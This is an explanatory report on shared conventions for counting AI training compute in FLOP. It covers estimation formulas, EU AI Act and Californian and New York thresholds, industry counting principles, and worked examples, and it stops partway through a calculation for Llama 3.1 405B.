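# Shared international conventions for counting training compute

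## What is counted when training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments and AI companies use it to identify models that need closer oversight. When a model's training compute passes a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on duties such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities. But countries share no rules about which operations to count, so two engineers working from the same records can arrive at different totals without either making a mistake. An international convention would supply those rules and make counts comparable across countries.

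### Operations, and operations per second

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, which is a computer's equivalent of scientific notation. A FLOP is a count. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and it describes a chip or a cluster of chips. The two stand to each other as kilometres stand to kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a policy paper from Oxford, give the example of one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, running at its peak speed for a week:

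312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Large models need far more than that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of the newer H100 chips, and the main stage of training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same main title, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

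Counts and speeds are easy to mix up, partly because many researchers write "FLOPS" for both. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses that spelling for a total. Software can add to the confusion. The ready-made FLOP counter used for *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) returned a speed, so the researchers had to remove its division by elapsed time to get a total.

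### Where the operations go

A language model consists mostly of parameters, often billions of them, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats two steps. In the first, the forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the model layer by layer, multiplying by the parameters and adding up the results, to predict the next token. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token.

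The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and works out how to change each parameter to reduce it. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations, one for its own parameters and one to pass the error to the layer before it. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of AI models, uses the same ratio in *Estimation*, the page that sets out its counting rules. Together the two passes come to six FLOP per parameter per token. This rule is old for the field but still in daily use. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), for example, uses it.

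The count needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, whose parameters are divided among subnetworks called "experts". Each token passes through only a few experts, and the parameters it passes through are called active parameters. Both Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues count operations on active parameters alone, because the others are not used for that token.

Developers build a model in stages, which don't all use the same mix of forward and backward passes. Pre-training runs the full cycle of forward and backward passes over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning runs the same cycle over a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates outputs, called rollouts, which takes only forward passes. A procedure then scores the rollouts, and further training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

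Synthetic data and distillation also involve computation by other models. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated, and producing it requires forward passes, often by a different model from the one in training. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the student depends on the teacher's forward passes and on all of the teacher's own training. Some of the operations that went into a model may therefore have happened on another company's chips, before the project began.

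The share of training compute used after pre-training has changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent approximately 20% of the compute budget of its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training. They also cite an extreme case from 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting only the training passes would leave out nearly all of the compute.

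### Why regulators chose this quantity

Heim and Koessler made the first full case for regulating by training compute. Their work is now dated, and part of their advice assumed that fine-tuning used only a small share of compute, as it did then. But later writers have largely kept their reasons for using this measure.

Researchers had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. These relationships are called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability. More able models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue goals that nobody intended, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these relationships is only approximate, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

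The main reason to use training compute is that better measures become available too late. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release. But a developer has to plan a training run that will use thousands of chips, and so can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A regulator can therefore act early, for example by requiring good security for the run itself.

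Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate, assuming a low rental price for chips, that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024 and a run of 10²⁵ about a tenth of that. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms, but this protection weakens over time because the number of operations a given sum buys roughly doubles about every two years.

Then there is checking. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many of them a customer used and for how long, and it can know this without seeing the customer's code or data. Physical traces help as well. *FLOP around and find out*, a post on an online forum, describes an estimator that works from a chip's power draw, its memory use and its traffic with other chips; its median error was about 10% on sample training runs in which nobody was trying to mislead it. A developer can't easily cheat by doing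 less, either. With the same methods, less compute gives a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a test score on purpose and keep the ability. (Methods do improve, and a better method gets the same ability from fewer operations. Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress and would adjust the threshold for it.)

These reasons support a modest role for training compute. Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter for selecting models to examine more closely, with precautions based on later tests. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, accepts the measure only until more direct measures of capability mature. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. Even that use depends on a link between compute and capability, which Epoch AI's *Three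 issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes as weakening.

Heim and Koessler give ease of measurement as a reason for using training compute, but they also observe that no standardised method for measuring it exists. They were not very concerned about this because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year, which would soon outweigh small differences in method. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to identify models far above a threshold. It is much weaker for models close to the threshold, and weaker still for two governments that want to check each other's figures.

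### Five things to fix

The floor area of a house raises the same difficulty. A seller advertises 160 square metres; the tax office has the house down as 135. Both can be right if the seller has included the garage. Someone who wants to compare two houses doesn't much care which rule is better, provided that both figures follow the same one. A rule that leaves no room for such differences has to fix five things, for houses and for training compute alike:

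- *What is measured.* For the house, the space between the inner walls or the whole footprint. For a model, the operations that the chips carried out or those that the training strictly needed.
- *The unit.* Square metres or square feet; and for compute, what makes up one operation.
- *The boundary.* With or without the garage; with or without fine-tuning, synthetic data or a teacher model. This is the counting boundary.
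- *The method.* A tape measure or the architect's plans; chip records or a calculation from the model's design.
- *The permitted error.* How far the figure may be off before it counts as wrong.

A counting convention is a set of rules that fixes all five. A single research team can choose almost any convention, as long as it applies it consistently. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* includes rollouts in its totals, excludes testing the model, and presents the results only for comparing its own experiments with one another. Problems arise when people compare figures from different organisations, which may have used different conventions.

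The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". For training compute, the choice of measurand can change a total by more than a third. The runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token, where the textbook rule gives six. Most of the excess came from recomputation, in which the computer discards intermediate results of the forward pass to save memory and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. The chips performed these extra operations, but the operations made no difference to the resulting model. For a similar reason, *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) reports useful compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for some 25 runs, separately from running time, an estimated 370 to 410 hours. It does not derive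 an efficiency figure from the two, in part because the older runs had no consistent definition of a useful FLOP.

Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step, so the total depends on how that step is counted. Epoch AI counts it as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do when stating speeds. Counting it as one would halve the reported total. Another question is whether operations should count equally regardless of numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number, because chips perform low-precision operations faster.

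Proposals disagree most about which computation to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Erben and colleagues start with every computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters, then add the computation used to produce training material that depends on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) counts all the compute a project used, except for work behind resources that were already openly available and activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues warn against exemptions of the second kind because safety and capability techniques are often hard to tell apart. The warning seems right to the extent that an exemption gives developers a reason to relabel their work. *Practical Principles* partly avoids these disagreements by proposing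 an itemised account, which lists each activity separately so that readers can calculate whichever total they need.

An architecture-based estimate calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieved. Across 23 cases, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The cases came from Epoch AI, which often has to work from incomplete public details, so a developer with its own logs should be able to make more accurate estimates.

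Published tolerances range from a few per cent to a factor of three, but they don't all cover the same kind of error. The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations, such as ignoring some minor layers of the model, if together they change the total by less than 5%. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it expects the true value to lie within a factor of three. Neither margin covers doubt about what counts as training compute. The JCGM calls this kind of doubt definitional uncertainty and treats it as the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of the quantity can reach. For example, if a rule doesn't specify whether rollouts count, better logs won't resolve the uncertainty.

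The European Commission (2025) settled all five in a single annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. To decide whether a model counts among the most powerful, the annex uses the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It measures compute in FLOP and counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. It lists examples of compute to include and compute that developers may leave out, such as recomputation. Developers may use either method, or another of their own, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission could have settled each point differently, and some of its answers may still change. The list of what developers may leave out "may change as technology evolves", so a total calculated under these rules needs a date.

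## Which laws and organisations ask for a count

A count starts with the rule that applies to the model. The rule sets the threshold and specifies, in varying detail, what the developer must add up. The European Commission has published several pages of instructions, while California's definition covers this in one sentence. Developers must decide for themselves whatever a rule leaves open.

### The European Union

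The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for identifying these models, but the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, gave one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble treats models of that size as general-purpose.

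The Commission based the figure on eight widely used small models, whose training compute it estimated at 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It had proposed a different value during the public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its original examples were not typical of the models that the Act should cover. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those examples purely for research.

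The 10²³ FLOP figure is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

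The Act itself sets the threshold with heavier consequences, 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above it "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack.

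Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Anything more exact comes from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The 10²⁵ threshold is therefore law, but much of what counts towards it is the Commission's interpretation as enforcer, which the court could reject.

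The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute. Suppose a developer uses an existing model to write training text, keeps the text private and trains a new model on it. Writing the text takes only forward passes, which don't update the new model's parameters, so the developer excludes that compute when comparing the total with the 10²³ threshold but includes it for the 10²⁵ threshold. The new model therefore has two correct totals, and a figure described only as "training compute under the EU guidelines" is ambiguous. The difference will seldom change an outcome, because the thresholds are a factor of 100 apart.

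A developer must make the first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats everything the developer later does to the model, even after release, as work on the same model. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the developer estimated it.

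The permitted error is too large to justify two significant figures. With a 30% margin, the true value behind a declared 2.3 × 10²⁵ could be anything from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The margin matters most just below the threshold. A developer could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith and report nothing, when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Developers must keep monitoring, which should reveal some of these cases because their records are better once training is under way.

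In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues judged that developers would usually be certain of passing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They proposed notification in stages: a first notice when the developer has decided how much compute to allocate, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. They thought the first notice would give the regulator time to prepare but little information about risk, because there would be no model to test yet.

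Passing 10²⁵ creates a presumption that a developer can contest by showing that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks. The burden of proof is on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't support the developer's case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when it is below the threshold, based on its capabilities or impact. It can fine a developer who should have notified the Commission and did not.

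These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

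### The United States

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as one designed for general use, adaptable to many distinct tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition doesn't give a method of estimation or a permitted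 error. It also doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer has to argue from the word "training" whether those belong in the total.

Under *California SB 53* (2025), training compute determines only whether a model is a frontier model. The additional duties for "large frontier developers" apply to companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small company therefore has fewer duties than a large company with the same frontier model. The Legislature's findings in the act state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

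California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The version described in a California State Assembly analysis combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have chosen the number of operations. SB 53's definition has no separate count for modifications and gives no body the job of changing the number.

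According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act originally covered models above 10²⁶ operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them. The governor signed that text in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and the amendments followed in 2026. The final version covers the same models as the Californian law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

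The amendments also changed which companies the Act covers. The original Act applied to "large developers", companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act instead uses California's test of $500 million in revenue. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster expects the changes to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

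Two jurisdictions will then share a threshold and a counting boundary, as an international convention would require on a larger scale. New York adopted the other state's definition, including its gaps. The state laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace them.

Two federal measures that used the same number are now history. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. The order also had a trigger for companies that rent out computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives it as a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network connections above 100 gigabits per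 second. This is a speed, but it is easy to relate to the other threshold:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That is the time such a cluster would need at full speed to reach the reporting threshold for models. The cluster would contain about 100,000 H100 chips, based on the peak speed the European Commission uses for that chip, 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

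Days before that, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the framework's requirements for "controlled models", those above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration rescinded the framework later the same year.

### China and proposals for a treaty

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and set no threshold in operations, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

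Writers who want a global agreement have reused existing numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025), a white paper, cites a cluster speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, with closer scrutiny for anyone who exceeds either. It defends compute as the primary trigger by arguing that tests of a finished model can't cover every risk. It also accepts that new designs and training techniques would soon make any fixed number outdated.

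The count would matter more under a treaty than it does under present laws. In Europe or California, a developer that passes the threshold faces paperwork, testing and reporting. If a treaty could halt a training run, developers and governments would have far more to gain from a favourable reading of what counts, so an undefined boundary would matter more.

### The laws in force compared

The table covers the EU and the two American states. New York's Act is already law but does not yet apply.

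| Rule | Threshold | Operations named | Status in October 2026 | Guidance on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Those that directly contribute to parameter updates | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Commission guidelines, not binding |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All that enhance capabilities before deployment, with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Commission guidelines, not binding |
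| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | In force since January 2026 | None in the definition |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 | None in the definition |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

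Even if the EU and California had the same threshold, they would still differ in which operations they count. If a developer used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and another 1 × 10²⁵ to generate training text that it kept private, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶ under the Commission's guidelines but 9.5 × 10²⁵ on a narrow reading of the Californian definition. If both thresholds were 10²⁶, the model would exceed only the EU's.

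### The argument over Europe's 10²⁵

The thresholds could become equal, because the EU may raise its own. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, there is no formula for automatic adjustment, so someone has to decide that a change is necessary.

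Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶. They argued that 10²⁵ covers too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the most advanced models. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. They observed that compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, which means it roughly doubles in six months. Regulators would have to allow for that doubling when setting the threshold so that it keeps covering the same share of models until the next review.

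As methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a regulator who wanted to keep track of that level would have to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues would do so only as a last resort, because it would bring in many old models. Society may also become better at coping with a given ability, which would favour a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues conclude that the right number depends on whether the regulator wants to follow the leading models or to cover every model above a fixed level of ability.

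The Act's wording favours the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission has said that it doesn't take this to mean a fixed level. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ fits poorly with that reading, and the fit gets worse each year as training compute grows. The strongest reason for caution about raising the threshold is that a model at 10²⁵ today may well be more capable than the leading models of 2023, when the EU chose the number, and society may not have adapted to such models since then. But the Commission can designate individual models, so it could still deal with dangerous ones below a higher threshold, provided it learns about them.

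Using Epoch AI's database, Kumar and Manning reported about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. To forecast later numbers, they projected the total compute available for AI, with growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed what share would go to training released models and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval 45 to 148).

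The EU may have to supervise more or fewer models than these totals suggest. Some developers won't release their models in Europe, and some image and video models may not qualify as general-purpose. But Epoch AI's list leaves out models that don't meet its criteria for notability, and companies that modify other developers' models may acquire duties of their own. These details have less effect on the finding most relevant to the dispute, which is that the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year.

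A relative threshold would avoid that growth. For a threshold always set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Developers couldn't be sure where such a threshold would be when they planned a run, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues raise both problems, but consider it more serious that the threshold may not properly account for better methods, which give similar abilities for less compute. Counting adds a further difficulty, because one company's total would set the threshold for everyone else, and a disagreement about what belongs in that total could affect everyone's duties.

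Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of an internal note.

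In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although he expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Mondaq's list of the main amendments that entered into force in July contains no change to the threshold.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rules

AI companies had written their own counting rules before the Commission published its guidelines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum published a brief on measuring training compute in 2024. At the time, governments and researchers were proposing safety measures tied to compute thresholds, and the Forum argued that these measures could not be consistent or proportionate without clear standards for measuring and reporting compute. The Forum presents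 its seven principles as the result of expert consensus.

Under two of the principles, every operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, and a developer may calculate from either the model's design or chip records. The Forum considers the design-based calculation more precise but accepts chip records for a first assessment, such as identifying models close enough to a threshold to need more careful work. A third principle allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

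The others narrow what a developer counts or reports. The developer does not count recomputation or versions of the model that it tried and discarded. If a product combines models that the developer never trained together, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, the developer counts each model separately. A developer that makes many variants of one base model has to report only the best one from each period of, for instance, six months.

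Most of these rules reduce either the total or the number of reports, and they come from companies that would have to do the counting and reporting. They therefore deserve scrutiny, but the individual arguments are mostly sound. The Commission later allowed the same exclusion for recomputation, and it too lets developers leave out the compute for failed experiments. It also counts operations equally at every precision, as the brief proposed. That rule doesn't favour developers, since low-precision operations take fewer resources but still count in full. The brief's weakness is that none of its seven principles covers synthetic data or the teacher model in distillation, so a developer who followed it to the letter would still have to decide how to treat them.

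### What developers publish

Developers seldom publish their training compute, and those who do often leave out how they obtained the figure, according to Erben and colleagues. Compute is so expensive that any large developer keeps careful accounts of it, and Erben and colleagues expect that such companies could easily produce a figure. Of the companies that had released reasoning models by the time of their study, only DeepSeek had described its training methods and use of compute in detail. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* likewise notes that developers have not officially published exact counts for proprietary models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class, so public figures for them are estimates.

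The new laws may change this less than expected. Under the AI Act, developers notify the Commission, which can ask how they reached their totals, but this doesn't make the calculations public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies regulators' reliance on self-reported figures as the common feature of compute rules across jurisdictions.

More often, developers publish figures from which a count can be calculated. Some give the number of parameters and training tokens, and others give chip-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. When the Commission chose its 10²³ indicator, it had to calculate the totals for its eight reference models from such figures, using parameters and tokens for six of them and chip-hours for the other two.

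Estimating operations from chip-hours alone requires an assumption about how much of their peak speed the chips achieved. For one language model, the developer had reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% of peak speed, which gave about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35%, the same hours would give about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer could have removed this uncertainty by publishing the actual percentage from its logs.

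## Estimating the operations in one training run

The architecture-based and hardware-based estimates each fit on one line, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right figure for each term.

### From the model's design

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token follows from the arithmetic in a single layer. A layer receives a token as a list of numbers and outputs a new list. A tiny layer that turns two numbers into three has six parameters, one for each pairing of an incoming and an outgoing number. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, so the forward pass takes 12 FLOP, or two per parameter.

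The backward pass starts from a signal that gives the effect of each of the three outputs on the error. The computer multiplies this signal by the parameters to find the effect of the two incoming numbers, which the layer before needs. That costs another 12 FLOP. It also multiplies the signal by the incoming numbers to find how each parameter should change, and adds the result to a running total for the batch, for 12 more. The backward pass therefore costs four FLOP per parameter, and both passes together cost six. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens:

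C = 6 × P × D

The formula ignores smaller operations such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. D counts a token each time it is used in training. One of the European Commission's reference models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission set D at about 10 trillion.

People who apply the formula to the same inputs get the same answer. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training Qwen3-1.7B took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The Commission lists the same total for an unnamed model with the same parameter and token counts.

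An invented model, Model M, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has 250 billion active parameters, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Pre-training alone puts Model M above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶.

In a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, which the company Reflection pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23.4 billion. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The full number would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, about 21 times as much, and would wrongly put Beam above the European threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use every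 parameter for every token. For other designs, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

The factor of six is too high when developers freeze part of a model, as they may when adding images to a text model. The computer doesn't have to calculate how a frozen parameter should change, which saves two of the six FLOP. Erben and colleagues therefore count four FLOP per token for every parameter and two more for each trainable one. For a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are trainable, this gives 420 billion FLOP per token instead of 600 billion, or 30% less. Frozen layers at the start of a model have no trainable layers before them, so they need only the forward pass, and even four FLOP is too many.

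Long contexts have the opposite effect. The context is the stretch of text that the model takes in at once, and a mechanism called attention relates each token to the earlier tokens in it. That work uses no parameters of its own, so 6PD leaves it out. Its size depends on the context length, n, and on the model's width, w, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A standard layer has about 12w² parameters and so needs about 24w² FLOP per token in the forward pass. Attention adds about 4w FLOP for each earlier token. A token has on average half the context before it, so attention adds about 2nw in total. The ratio of the two is

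2nw ÷ 24w² = n ÷ 12w

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, both for attention and for the parameters, so the ratio between the two stays the same. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the operation count with a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67% with a context of 131,072 tokens.

Meta used long contexts for only about 5% of the training tokens, so the attention operations they required added little to the whole run. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of 6 to 7%. They recommend the simple formula unless most of the training uses contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Developers can also reduce attention operations by blocking attention between unrelated documents in the same context. Reflection did this for Beam, and attention made up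 only about 2% of the operations in pre-training.

The Commission also limits the formula to models that are large relative to their context, but its condition seems to contain an error. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The ratio above shows that the model's width should be compared with that figure instead. As written, the condition would allow the formula for a model with a billion parameters and a context of a billion tokens, so it excludes almost no models.

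### From the chips

The hardware-based estimate needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the time they ran, in seconds. Both appear in the cluster operator's records. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. H is the peak speed of one chip at the numerical precision used, taken from the manufacturer's data sheet. For a cluster with more than one type of chip, H is a weighted average. U is the utilisation.

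Model M's developer uses 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 35% of it. Together the chips deliver

50,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

At that speed, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP take about 1.7 million seconds, or 20 days.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four figures to obtain. Chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for results from other chips. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models, but Beam's pre-training averaged 18%, and the figure for a later stage, with contexts of around 512,000 tokens, was 7.7%. An outsider who assumed 40% for that later stage would overestimate the operations fivefold.

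The Commission may have made this mistake when it assumed 50% utilization for a one-billion-parameter model on its reference list. Under the 6PD formula, its total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the list. More probably, the chips ran far below 50%, or the hours included work other than training passes through this model.

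Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second. Meta trained an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters at about 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 47% of the chip's peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a utilisation of 49.46% for the same run.

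If U is calculated in this way, from tokens per second and the rule of six, then the hardware-based estimate, which multiplies U by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed, equals 6P times the number of tokens. That is also the architecture-based estimate, so agreement between the two confirms little beyond the record of chips and hours. An independent estimate needs a utilisation figure measured from the chips' activity, or at least one that doesn't depend on the developer's statements about the model.

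A utilisation figure must also be multiplied by the same peak speed it was calculated from. *Deep Ignorance* reports a measured speed of 558 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100 chip. This is 56% of the manufacturer's peak of 989 × 10¹², but 70% of the 794.5 × 10¹² that one engineering handbook gives as achievable in practice. Multiplying the manufacturer's peak by 70% would overestimate the operations by about a quarter.

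### Two real runs

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all of its 405 billion parameters are active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

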